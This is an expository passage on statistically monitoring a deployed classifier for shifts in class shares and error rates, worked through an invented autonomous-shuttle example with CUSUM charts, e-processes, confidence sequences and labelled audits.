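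False detections cause the opposite error. Suppose the invented shuttle passes a life-size poster of a cyclist twice an hour and labels it "cyclist" each time. The confusion matrix covers only mistakes about real vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't account for posters. The correction turns the 2 extra labels into 2.5 extra cyclists an hour, which raises the estimate from 4 to 6.5, above the limit of 6.2. A map of where the shuttle assigns "cyclist" labels would reveal the poster within a day.

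Missed objects are the more dangerous error because they lower the estimated encounter rate, which makes conditions look safer than they are. If fog reduces the fraction of cyclists that the invented detector finds from 95% to 60% while the true rate stays at 4 an hour, detections fall from 3.8 to 2.4 an hour. A monitor that still applied the clear-weather correction would report 2.5 cyclists an hour, while the shuttle would be missing 1.6 of the actual 4.

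## Deciding when an encounter rate has changed

Suppose the example shuttle's corrected estimate for one week is 2.6% cyclists, give or take 0.6 percentage points. The safety engineer could ask whether the share differs from the assumed 2%, whether it exceeds the tolerable limit of 3.1%, or whether it has changed recently. These questions can have different answers. A route that has always had 2.6% cyclists differs from the assumption, but its share is tolerable and has not changed. On a route that goes from 1.6% to 2.4%, the share has risen by half, but both figures are within the range the safety case allows.

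The safety case depends mainly on whether the share exceeds the tolerable share, because its claim is that the risk meets a limit. Neither a difference from the assumed share nor a recent change makes the shuttle unsafe by itself, but someone should correct the record for the first and find the cause of the second.

### What the absence of an alarm proves

Most statistical tests start from a null hypothesis, a statement that stands until the data contradict it. If the null hypothesis is "the share is still 2%", very little data will hardly ever contradict it, so an engineer could avoid nearly all alarms by counting for only ten minutes a week.

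To support the safety case, the engineer has to reverse the test, so that the null hypothesis is "the share is at least 3.1%" and the counts must be low enough to reject it. The table shows what the engineer can establish about the invented shuttle from 1,000 encounters, or five hours of service. When cyclists replace vehicles, true shares of 2%, 3.1% and 4% produce predicted shares of 2.94%, 3.80% and 4.52%. The figures use the normal approximation and treat the confusion matrix as exact.

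| Conclusion, with a 5% chance of error | Predicted cyclist share required | Chance of reaching it if the true share is 2% | Chance if it is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share is above the assumed 2% | Above 3.8% | 5% | 86% |
| The share is above the tolerable 3.1% | Above 4.8% | Under 0.1% | 34% |
| The share is below the tolerable 3.1% | Below 2.8% | 40% | 0.4% |

A predicted share between 2.8% and 3.8% supports none of these conclusions, and more than half of five-hour periods in ordinary traffic end with a predicted share in that range. The engineer needs about 4,800 encounters, or 24 hours of traffic, for a 95% chance of showing that an ordinary share of 2% is below the tolerable share.

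### Tests on a fixed window

The simplest test for a single class is the binomial test. Its statistic is the number of "cyclist" labels among a fixed number of encounters. If the assumption holds and encounters are independent, the predicted share exceeds the following threshold in about 5% of windows:

0.0294 + 1.645 × √(0.0294 × 0.9706 / 1,000) = 0.038

If the invented shuttle's cyclist share rises to 4%, the test detects the rise in 86% of five-hour windows. The test's threshold of 3.8% is, by coincidence, also the predicted share at the tolerable limit, so a route exactly at the limit would set off the test only about half the time.

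The chi-squared test covers all classes at once. The engineer squares the difference between each label's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds the results across labels. With three classes, a total above 5.99 occurs by chance in about 5% of windows. The invented shuttle expects 789.6 "vehicle", 181 "pedestrian" and 29.4 "cyclist" labels per 1,000 encounters. At a 4% cyclist share, the average counts give a total of 8.9, almost all from cyclists, and the test detects the rise about 73% of the time. It is less sensitive than the binomial test because it also responds to falls and to changes in other classes. But it would easily detect the extra pedestrians on market day, which a test of cyclists alone would miss.

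Hourly rates are usually modeled with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events at a constant average rate. The expected count for the invented shuttle is 5.9 "cyclist" labels an hour. A limit of 11 or more labels gives a false alarm in 3.8% of hours, but it detects a rise to a 4% share in only 30% of hours. Over five hours the limit is 40 labels, and the test detects the rise about 80% of the time. Unlike the two tests of shares, the Poisson test also responds when all traffic increases and the mix stays the same.

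Lipton and colleagues based a test on the same result as their estimator. Under the estimator's three conditions, the true class shares are unchanged exactly when the predicted shares are unchanged. An engineer can therefore use any standard two-sample test to compare predictions from a reference period with predictions from service, and that test's error guarantee applies. In experiments on handwritten digits, the false alarm rate stayed at its intended level, and the test detected shifts almost as well as one that used the true labels. It was more sensitive when the classifier was better.

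This test does not use the confusion matrix, so errors in the matrix cannot cause a false alarm. But it shows only that the mix differs, and with enough data any such test will flag harmless differences. If the hypothetical operator compared four weeks of service with predictions on the 20,000 recorded encounters, a true share of 2.3% would raise an alarm about half the time.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

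A 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tests. The hypothetical shuttle completes two five-hour windows a day, which makes 20 tests in ten days. The probability of at least one false alarm in that time is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A dashboard that tests the latest 1,000 encounters after every new encounter runs many more tests, although successive results are similar.

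Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, point out that the chi-squared test has this problem too, since someone who keeps testing after each new observation will eventually reject a true hypothesis. They trace the habit of designing tests for a single use to agricultural field trials, where all the results arrived at the end of the season.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured how often repeated testing gives false alarms in a different kind of monitoring. Many companies use one language model to score another's output, and an unannounced update can change how the scoring model behaves. Li repeatedly gave the scoring model items that people had already scored, and tested whether the gap between its scores and theirs had changed. A z-test on a rolling window, run at every observation with a 5% threshold, gave a false alarm on 75% of 60 streams in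 which nothing had changed, and on 67% of such streams in a second dataset.

| Method in Li's comparison | Streams with a false alarm, first and second dataset | Real but subtle model update detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | Many alarms came before the update |
| Page–Hinkley chart, calibrated on unchanged streams | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The Page–Hinkley chart is related to the cumulative sum chart, and an e-process is a running measure of evidence designed for continuous checking. The results come from scores rather than counts of cyclists, so a vehicle's rolling test would have a different false alarm rate. But the z-test failed because a threshold meant for a single look was applied hundreds of times, and that problem would arise with any data.

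### The cumulative sum chart

A window also discards information. If the cyclist share rises halfway through a window, the test mixes old traffic with new, and at the end of the window it starts again from nothing. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page devised for industrial quality control, avoids fixed windows. After each encounter, the monitor adds a step to a running total, and it resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

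new total = max(0, old total + step)

The step is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new label at the raised share divided by its probability at the assumed share. For a chart designed to detect a rise from 2% to 4% cyclists on the invented shuttle, the steps are:

- for a "cyclist" label, log(0.0452 / 0.0294) = 0.430
- for any other label, log(0.9548 / 0.9706) = −0.0164

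In ordinary traffic these steps add up to about −0.66 an hour, so the total stays near zero. At a 4% cyclist share they add up to about +0.75 an hour, so the total climbs until it reaches the alarm threshold.

The usual guarantee for such a chart is its average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) shows that a threshold of b gives an average run length of at least e to the power of b. An average run length of at least 100,000 encounters, or about seven weeks of service, therefore needs a threshold of log(100,000), or 11.5. In the invented example, the total rises by 0.75 an hour, so it reaches this threshold in about 15 hours, or roughly 3,000 encounters.

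The same figure comes from dividing log(100,000) by 0.0038, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that one encounter provides once the share has changed. It is small because most encounters are with vehicles and pedestrians whether or not the share has changed. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models and estimates that each token, a short piece of text, provides about 3.5 units of evidence after a model starts to make things up. That is about 900 times as much as one encounter provides on the invented shuttle, so an alarm can follow within a few tokens.

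Fifteen hours is a cautious figure because the rule sets the threshold higher than necessary. With a threshold of 11.5, a standard approximation puts the real average run length in the tens of millions of encounters. A threshold of about 5.7, which the engineers can find by simulation, gives the intended 100,000 and reduces the average delay to about 1,300 encounters, or six and a half hours. (Halme and Koivunen also give the divided logarithm as a lower limit on delay, but only as false alarms become extremely rare, so the two results do not conflict.) The engineers should run the simulation, since it takes an afternoon and shortens the average delay by about eight and a half hours for every real change.

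A binomial test on five-hour windows would not be much worse, taking about 1,500 encounters with the same frequency of false alarms. The chart's advantage is larger when the rise is small compared with what one window can detect. In *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, Mousavi and Reynolds calculated the delays for a defect rate that doubles from 1% to 2%, with slight correlation between items. A chart based on windows of 100 items took about 1,680 items to raise an alarm, while a CUSUM with the same frequency of false alarms took about 850. Reynolds and Stoumbos had also found earlier that the CUSUM was substantially faster than grouping items into samples.

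When the distributions before and after the change are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. The Shiryaev–Roberts chart is similar to the CUSUM, but it adds up the evidence for every possible starting time of the change, while the CUSUM keeps only the strongest. In simulations by Halme and Koivunen, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart detected late changes faster than the CUSUM but was slower when the change came at the start.

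The chart is slow to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the invented share rises only to the tolerable 3.1%, the total climbs by about 0.11 an hour and takes more than 100 hours to reach 11.5. At a summer share of 2.5%, the total still drifts downwards, which suits this safety case because 2.5% is within its range.

Errors in the baseline can be more troublesome. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) deals with the common case where the starting proportion isn't known exactly. Suppose the invented classifier mislabels 1.4% of vehicles as cyclists, but the test set gave 1.0%. The share of ordinary traffic it labels as cyclists is then 3.26%, and the average run length of the simulated chart falls from 100,000 encounters to about 20,000. Taking the baseline from predictions in an accepted reference period, as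 in the test by Lipton and colleagues, avoids most of this error.

### Evidence that stays valid at every look

An e-process gives a stronger guarantee than an average run length does. It starts at 1, and each observation multiplies it by a number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio meets this condition. For the invented shuttle, a "cyclist" label multiplies the e-process by 1.54, and any other label multiplies it by 0.984.

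A gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having £20. Similarly, if the share is still 2%, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however often the engineer looks and whenever they stop. For an error probability α, the threshold is 1/α.

If the invented shuttle starts service on a route where cyclists already make up 4% of encounters, the evidence reaches 20 after about 800 encounters, or four hours. But if it first spends a week in ordinary traffic, the evidence shrinks almost to zero. If the share of cyclists then rises to 4%, the evidence takes about six days of service just to return to 1. A plain e-process is therefore suited to testing whether the assumption was right from the start, but it can be very slow to detect a later change.

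The remedy is to start a new e-process at every encounter and combine the results. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this approach and proves lower bounds on the average run length without assuming that observations are independent and identically distributed. For a single known rise, one version of the method is the ordinary CUSUM.

The plain e-process limits the probability of even one false alarm in the shuttle's lifetime, whereas the restarted version limits only how often false alarms occur on average. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that limiting the probability of a false alarm often makes detection slower. For a vehicle that will run for years, a false alarm every few months is acceptable if investigating it takes an hour, so controlling the average run length is usually the better choice.

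Engineers rarely know how large a rise to test for. Lindon and Malek's sequential multinomial test doesn't require them to choose a size, because it averages over all possible class shares using a Dirichlet distribution. The test divides the average probability of the observed labels under that distribution by their probability under the assumed shares, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level. In one simulation, the assumed shares were 10%, 40% and 50%, and the true shares were 10%, 30% and 60%. The test rejected the assumed shares at the 5% level after 144 observations. Lindon and Malek also describe a streaming company that used this approach to compare two versions of its software and took less than a second to find a bug affecting about 60% of devices.

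The shares that the test has not rejected form a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that updates with the data. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true shares. An ordinary 95% interval has that coverage only for a single look at the data. A typical confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval, even at the sample size for which engineers tune it.

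### Testing the tolerable limit directly

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning system should ignore benign shifts, which may be large but leave performance almost unchanged. Their null hypothesis is that the risk in service exceeds the risk on the original data by no more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper bound on the original risk from a fixed labelled sample, and a lower bound on the risk in service from a confidence sequence. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. They split the permitted error probability equally between the two bounds. The method also works with a fixed limit on the risk in service, and it allows conditions to keep changing as long as the observations are independent.

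Podkopaev and Ramdas need true labels for at least some inputs in service. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests the same kind of hypothesis. For class shares there is a shortcut, because under label shift the invented shuttle's risk is a weighted sum of its predicted shares. Solving the confusion matrix equations for the class risks gives a score for each label:

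| Label (invented data) | Score |
|---|---|
| "Vehicle" | −0.015 |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.196 |
| "Cyclist" | 1.477 |

The average score over all encounters estimates the risk per encounter. For the assumed mix, it is 0.067, which matches the risk calculation. The limit is 0.080. The monitor can put a confidence sequence around this average and compare it with the limit. One test then covers rises in encounters with cyclists, rises in encounters with pedestrians, and any combination of the two.

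If the confusion matrix were exact, the upper end of the sequence would typically fall below 0.080 after about 3,600 encounters, or 18 hours, in ordinary traffic. The hypothetical operator cannot yet claim this, because sampling error in the test set already puts the upper bound on the risk slightly above the limit.

A running average also responds slowly to change. Suppose the invented shuttle runs for four weeks at a risk of 0.067, and then the cyclist share rises to 4%, which raises the risk to 0.091. The average since the start would take nearly five more weeks to pass 0.080. The engineer should restart the average every four weeks, to match the period in the safety case, and run a CUSUM alongside it to detect sudden changes.

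### Confirming a shift that the engineers expected

Sometimes the engineers know what change to expect. If the invented town announces a cycle lane, they might forecast that the cyclist share will double, and then want to know whether the first weeks of traffic support the forecast. Choi (2026) developed a test for this situation in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*.

Before seeing the new data, the practitioner states how the class shares will change and adjusts the model's predicted probabilities to match. As each true outcome becomes known, the monitor divides the adjusted model's probability for that outcome by the original model's. The running product of these ratios is an e-process, and when it passes 1/α the data support the adjustment. The expected number of outcomes needed is about log(1/α) divided by the average log ratio, so the practitioner can estimate it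 in advance.

For the invented shuttle, most of this evidence comes from ambiguous encounters. If the original model gives an encounter a 30% chance of being a cyclist, the forecast raises this to 47%. If a person then confirms that it was a cyclist, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.56. If the original model was already 99% sure, the factor is only about 1.005. The test compares outcomes with predictions for the given images, so a clear image adds little evidence. If people are labelling a random sample anyway, the engineers would do better to compare the proportion of cyclists in it with 2% and 4%. That would take about 380 labelled encounters. Counting predictions would take about 800 encounters but no manual labelling.

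Choi tested the method only on simulated regression problems, in which the model predicts a number, not a class. A positive result supports the direction of the forecast but does not measure the size of the change. In the invented town, the method could confirm a forecast of 4% even if the rate had risen only to 3.5%.

A later paper, *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026), adds a boundary for rejecting a forecast and a comparison for changes large enough to justify action. This comparison uses the distribution at the edge of what is tolerable instead of the original one. On the invented shuttle, the engineer would compare a share of 4% with the tolerable limit of 3.1% instead of the assumed 2%. Showing that the share exceeds the limit takes about 4,400 encounters, or 22 hours, compared with four hours to show that it exceeds the assumption. Choi also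 warns that a different kind of change can produce the same evidence, so an alarm does not identify its cause.

### Groups, rush hours and seasons

Cyclists often ride together, so one "cyclist" label makes another more likely. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated how this kind of correlation affects a CUSUM for a defect rate of 1% that was designed assuming items are independent.

| Correlation between successive items | Items between false alarms, on average |
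|---|---|
| 0 | 29,200 |
| 0.1 | 12,700 |
| 0.2 | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,300 |

When 1% of items are defective, a correlation of 0.1 between successive items raises the chance of a defect right after another defect to 10.9%. Mousavi and Reynolds designed a chart whose steps depend on the previous item as well as the current one. At a correlation of 0.2, with thresholds reset to give equal false alarms, it detected a doubling of the defect rate about 20% sooner than the ordinary chart.

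Window tests have the same weakness. If all of the invented shuttle's "cyclist" labels came in pairs, the variance of the count would double, and the 5% binomial test would give false alarms in about 12% of windows. E-processes have it too. They allow the probability of a "cyclist" label to vary, but that probability, given everything seen so far, must match the null hypothesis. It does not when the previous encounter was the first rider in a group.

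A practical remedy is to measure how much the count varies between five-hour blocks of the field recordings and widen the threshold to match. The invented recordings contain only 20 such blocks, so the variance estimate could easily be wrong by a third. Counting each group as one event in the test, while still counting every rider when calculating the risk, removes much of the problem.

Encounter rates also vary with the time of day. Suppose cyclists make up 4% of the invented shuttle's encounters in two rush hours a day and 1.5% in the other eight hours. The daily average is the assumed 2%, but the hourly Poisson limit of 11 labels would trigger an alarm in about three rush hours out of ten. The engineers can give each hour of the day its own expected share, or use windows that each contain one rush hour. In a CUSUM, they can calculate the steps from the expected share for the current hour.

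Lindon and Malek show how to avoid modelling the cycle when two streams share it. If rain, holidays and rush hours multiply both event rates by the same factor, that factor cancels when the monitor records only which stream produced each event. For example, if two shuttles run the same timetable on the same route, each should produce about half of all "cyclist" labels, whether at 8 a.m. or at noon. A persistent imbalance suggests a fault in one vehicle. But this comparison cannot detect a rise in cyclists that affects both shuttles equally.

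The streaming company had treated its sign-up rate as constant, but the intervals in one confidence sequence were inconsistent with each other, which would be very unlikely if the rate were constant. When Lindon and Malek assumed only that the ratio of sign-up rates between two versions of the page was constant, the inconsistency disappeared, and they could identify the better version in about one week instead of nine.

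Seasonal changes are harder to account for because a year of recordings contains only one July. Some engineers let the baseline follow recent data, for example by comparing each month with the one before. This stops seasonal alarms, but it can also hide steady growth. If the cyclist share in our invented example grows by 5% a month, from 2.0% to 2.1% in the first month, it doubles in just over 14 months, and no single step is large enough to detect reliably. A moving baseline is acceptable for finding sudden changes, as long as the engineers also test the share against a fixed tolerable limit.

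### Many classes and many routes

Testing each class separately produces more false alarms as the number of classes grows. A traffic sign classifier with 43 classes and a 5% test for each would raise about two false alarms per check on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which leaves about 0.1% for each sign and keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%.

For many parallel e-processes, Choi recommends a less strict method called e-BH, which limits the expected fraction of alarms that are false. The engineer ranks the streams from strongest evidence to weakest. To raise alarms for the top k streams out of K, the k-th must have evidence of at least K / (αk). For 43 signs and α of 0.05, a single alarm requires evidence of 860, but ten alarms require only 86 from the weakest of the ten. Choi states this for independent streams. Class shares are dependent,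 because one can rise only if another falls, but Wang and Ramdas, who introduced the method, proved that it also works for dependent streams.

However, the error budget should not be split equally among classes. An operator could reasonably give most of it to the few classes whose growth would raise the risk, or avoid splitting it by testing the single risk score instead.

Routes need separate tests more than classes do. Suppose an operator runs 50 shuttles, each on its own route and with equal traffic. If 49 routes have 2% cyclists and one riverside route has 10%, the fleet average is 2.16%, well within the safety case, but the risk on the riverside route is twice the limit. Collecting more fleet data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

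Li found a similar effect in a study of language models. When quality fell mildly in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, even when it sampled 30% of the items for expensive scoring. Monitors that tracked each topic separately detected it at the same sampling rates.

Separate charts for 50 routes produce 50 times as many false alarms. If each chart gives one false alarm per 100,000 encounters on its own route, the invented fleet gets about one a day. To bring the whole fleet back to one in seven weeks, each chart needs an average run length of five million encounters. The threshold that guarantees this is only 15.4, up from 11.5, because it depends on the logarithm of the run length. The delay in detecting a rise to 4% grows from 15 hours to about 20, and the riverside route would cause an alarm in about three hours. The extra delay is worth accepting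 to avoid missing a dangerous route, so an operator should pool routes only after testing them separately.

### Rare classes and zero sightings

For a rare class, a change in the encounter rate can be detected from the time between encounters. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* gives tables for a chart that counts the items between events. This chart is equivalent to a CUSUM on single items. The tables cover baseline proportions from 4% down to 0.1%, and the paper includes a method for extending them to 0.01%.

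No chart can detect a small change quickly when events are rare. Suppose the invented shuttle meets a horse rider once a month and recognises every one. If the rate doubles, an e-process with a 5% error probability takes about eight months to detect the change. It would detect a tenfold rise in about a week if the engineers had designed the test for a rise of that size. For rare classes, engineers can therefore realistically monitor only for large increases.

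Zero sightings put an upper limit on the rate. If events are independent and the true average number in a period is 3, the probability of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%. After a period with no sightings, the engineer can be 95% confident that the average for such a period is at most 3. A 70-hour week without a horse rider shows only that the invented shuttle meets at most one every 23 hours on average. If its safety case assumes at most one in 10,000 hours, the engineer needs 30,000 hours without a sighting to support that assumption with the same confidence, which takes more than eight years at ten hours a day.

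These limits apply to sightings, but a classifier can miss horse riders or report ones that aren't there. If it recognises only half of all horse riders, the upper limit doubles. If it has no label for them, it will never predict one, so zero predictions are not evidence that riders are absent. False positives can also make a count of zero impossible. If one encounter in 1,000 produced a false "horse rider" label, the shuttle would report about 14 a week on a route without horses. People could check 14 recorded encounters in a few minutes, so manual review is far more practical for rare classes than for common ones.

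The invented fleet of 50 shuttles would accumulate 30,000 hours in 60 days. If none of them met a horse rider, the operator could claim that the fleet's average rate is below one per 10,000 hours. But each route would have contributed only 600 hours, so the rate on any particular route, such as one that passes a riding school, could still be as high as one per 200 hours.

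## Checking that the classifier's errors have not changed

Suppose a month of counts from the invented shuttle looks normal. The classifier labelled 2.9% of encounters "cyclist", the corrected share is 2.0%, the estimated risk is 0.067 and no chart has raised an alarm. The number of cyclists may still have doubled, and the real risk may be three times the limit. The corrected share and the estimated risk both depend on a confusion matrix that engineers measured before the shuttle entered service. If the classifier's error rates have changed since then, both estimates can be too high or too low.

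### Two changes that produce misleading counts

In the bike-rack case, which is invented, holidaymakers arrive with bicycles on the backs of their cars. The classifier now labels 3% of vehicles "cyclist", up from 1%, and the number of real cyclists stays the same. The predicted cyclist share almost matches the one that a true doubling of cyclists would produce:

cyclists double: 0.78 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.0452

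bike racks: 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0454

The risks are very different. If cyclists really double, the risk is 0.091, which is over the limit of 0.080. The extra errors in the bike-rack case mostly cause needless stops:

0.80 × (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 0.1) + 0.18 × 0.23 + 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.069

Counting for longer would not help the engineers tell whether the mix of classes or the classifier's errors had changed. With the old confusion matrix, a mix of 78.2% vehicles, 17.8% pedestrians and 4.0% cyclists would produce exactly the same predicted shares as the bike racks do.

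In the cargo-bike case, also invented, a delivery firm puts as many cargo bikes on the route as there are ordinary cyclists. They replace vehicles, so cyclists now make up 4% of encounters. The cargo bikes carry large boxes, and the classifier labels nine in ten of them "vehicle" and the rest "pedestrian". Over all cyclists, recognition falls from 80% to 40%, and the fraction labelled "vehicle" rises from 10% to 50%. The predicted cyclist share barely moves, because twice as many cyclists at half the recognition rate produce the same number of correct labels:

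0.78 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.03 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.0292

The risk, however, is now:

0.78 × 0.002 + 0.18 × 0.23 + 0.04 × (0.50 × 10 + 0.10 × 2) = 0.251

| Invented situation | Predicted vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist shares | Corrected cyclist share | Real cyclist share | Estimated risk | Real risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 79.0%, 18.1%, 2.9% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Cyclists double | 77.2%, 18.3%, 4.5% | 4.0% | 4% | 0.091 | 0.091 |
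| Bike racks | 77.4%, 18.1%, 4.5% | 4.0% | 2% | 0.091 | 0.069 |
| Cargo bikes | 78.8%, 18.3%, 2.9% | 2.0% | 4% | 0.067 | 0.251 |

The bike racks cause a false alarm, which wastes some time. The cargo bikes cause no alarm, although the shuttle now mistakes a cyclist for a vehicle 4 times an hour, up from 0.4. Even after four weeks, the predicted shares would differ from those of ordinary traffic by about as much as expected by chance. A test designed to show that the risk is below 0.080 would usually succeed.

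A monitor that raises no alarm therefore supports the safety case only together with recent evidence that the confusion matrix is still accurate. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes the same problem in classifiers that block unsafe text in language-model applications. Harmful text that such a classifier misses passes through as ordinary traffic, so the number of blocked items does not change.

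### Why error rates change

The bike racks and the cargo bikes change what a class looks like, which breaks the label shift assumption. More gradual changes have the same effect, such as evenings getting darker, a camera lens getting scratched or a town repainting its buses. Average error rates also change when a difficult condition, such as rain, becomes more common.

A new kind of object, such as an electric scooter, has no row in the matrix. The test set contained no cargo bikes, so it makes little difference to the counts whether an engineer calls a cargo bike a new class or an unusual cyclist.

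Even a software update that improves the classifier can mislead a monitor. Suppose an update to the invented classifier raises the recognition of cyclists from 80% to 90% and also raises the fraction of vehicles labelled "cyclist" from 1% to 2%. If the remaining missed cyclists divide evenly between the other labels, the risk falls from 0.067 to 0.056. But a monitor that still used the old matrix would report 3.3% cyclists, above the tolerable 3.1%. Salako and Muhammad list further training and a change of decision threshold among the updates that can alter error probabilities, and they restrict their results to periods between such changes. Updates are the easiest cause of changed errors to manage, because the engineers know when they happen and can rerun the test set on every new version.

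People also change their behavior in response to a classifier. Cyclists who learn that the hypothetical shuttle always gives way may ride closer in front of it, where the camera captures only part of the bicycle. Attackers look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so past error rates are a poor guide to future ones. Sandoval and Topcu list adversaries who adapt as one reason safety classifiers for language models get worse after deployment.

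Engineers usually prepare for change by describing the operating domain in human terms, such as rain, darkness and road layout. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that this misses much of what affects a neural network, which works on arrays of numbers. They show an example in which a network labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, in which an automated driving system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Fog or rain may be hard for people but not for a particular network, and the reverse may also be true. In their view, a more detailed human description would close a few gaps and could create false confidence. They propose examining the network to find which inputs it handles badly, and basing the safety analysis and the monitoring on those inputs.

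Ryan and McDermid's position paper has no experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the approach is. Human descriptions also have some value, since fog appears to reduce detection in the driving images that Herd and colleagues tested. But the cargo bikes support the argument, because they appear in daylight, on the usual streets and in dry weather, so none of the conditions in the shuttle's records changes. This favours checks that don't require anyone to guess in advance which conditions matter. The simplest is to label a random sample of encounters.

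### Why counting cannot check itself

It is hard to design an algorithm that estimates both the class shares and the error rates from unlabelled data. Moreo (2025) explains why in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, which proves that three problems are equivalent when there are two classes: calibrating a classifier's probabilities on new data, estimating class shares, and predicting the classifier's accuracy. A perfect method for any one of them would also solve the other two.

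The proof divides the data by predicted label. Suppose an oracle could give the accuracy of the invented shuttle's classifier on any set of encounters, treating everything except cyclists as one class. In 1,000 ordinary encounters, the classifier labels about 29 "cyclist", and the oracle gives an accuracy of 54% for those, so 16 are cyclists. For the other 971 it gives 99.6%, so the classifier missed another 4 cyclists, which brings the total to the true number, 20. Conversely, a perfect counter could count the real cyclists in each group, and those counts would give the accuracy.

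A method that counted cyclists correctly under every possible change would also have to detect every change in the error rates. Real methods assume that only certain things change, and they can fail when that assumption is wrong. Moreo tested calibration methods on reviews of films and businesses, using classifiers trained on one source and applied to another. In this setting, called covariate shift, the text changes but its relation to the label is assumed to stay the same. Versions of expectation-maximisation, which works well under label shift, performed worse than other methods. Two estimators that both assume label shift therefore provide little protection if that assumption is wrong, and an engineer needs information from outside the classifier to check whether its errors have changed.

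### Labelled audits

A labelled audit is a sample of operational encounters whose true classes people determine independently of the classifier. For the invented shuttle, someone watches the stored video of each sampled encounter without seeing the classifier's label. The video can show the object passing close by, so many objects that were hard to classify at 30 metres become easy to label.

Salako and Muhammad recommend fixing the rule for determining the correct answer in advance and keeping it independent of the classifier's own score. The correct answer can be hard to establish for a classifier that decides whether to intervene. If a vehicle brakes and nothing happens, braking may still have been unnecessary. An assessor has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on the simulation's model. The correct answer is easier to establish for object classes,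 because braking doesn't change whether the object is a cyclist.

A random sample is the simplest design and gives unbiased estimates of both the class shares and the error rates, but it contains few examples of a rare class. In 1,000 random encounters, the invented shuttle meets only about 20 cyclists, or 40 if their share has doubled. If the classifier recognises 16 out of 20, the 95% interval for the recognition rate is 56% to 94%. Estimating a rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 cyclists, or 12,300 random encounters, which is most of a week's traffic.

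A stratified audit samples each predicted label separately. The table shows what an engineer would find among the "cyclist" and "vehicle" labels.

| Invented situation | "Cyclist" labels that are correct | "Vehicle" labels that are really cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 54% | 0.25% |
| Cyclists double | 71% | 0.52% |
| Bike racks | 35% | 0.26% |
| Cargo bikes | 55% | 2.5% |

Checking 100 "cyclist" labels is enough to tell whether the classifier is mislabeling bike racks or cyclist encounters have really doubled, because about 35 labels would be correct if the bike racks were the cause and about 71 if encounters had doubled. The shuttle produces 100 "cyclist" labels in about 11 hours. A random sample would need about 2,200 encounters to include 100 such labels.

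However, the same check would not detect the cargo bikes, since 55% is almost the normal figure. Any procedure in which people review only the classifier's reports of a dangerous class has this serious weakness. The missed cyclists are labelled "vehicle". In a sample of 400 "vehicle" labels, the engineer would expect 1 cyclist in ordinary traffic and 10 in the cargo-bike case. An alarm set at 4 or more cyclists would go off about 2% of the time in ordinary traffic and about 99% of the time in the cargo-bike case. Stratifying saves little work here, because about 510 random encounters would already contain 400 "vehicle" labels.

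Smaller changes take more labels to detect. Suppose the invented classifier's recognition of cyclists falls from 80% to 65% and the additional missed cyclists are all labelled "vehicle". The risk rises to 0.097, which is over the limit, but only 0.63% of the objects labelled "vehicle" are then cyclists. Detecting this change 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms, requires checking about 3,200 "vehicle" labels. At ten seconds each, that takes about nine hours, which seems a reasonable amount of time to spend each month for a vehicle that carries passengers.

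The engineers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from objects that the classifier labelled "vehicle" but gave a noticeable probability of being a "cyclist". They should still sample some objects that it confidently labelled "vehicle", because it may be very confident that a cargo bike is a van.

Results from a stratified audit have to be weighted by the predicted shares. For ordinary traffic, the cyclist share is:

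0.7896 × 0.0025 + 0.181 × 0.011 + 0.0294 × 0.544 = 0.020

The three terms are the numbers of cyclists that the classifier labelled "vehicle", "pedestrian" and "cyclist". Dividing each by their total gives the cyclist row of the confusion matrix. None of this assumes label shift, so the audit can check both the counts and the matrix used to correct them.

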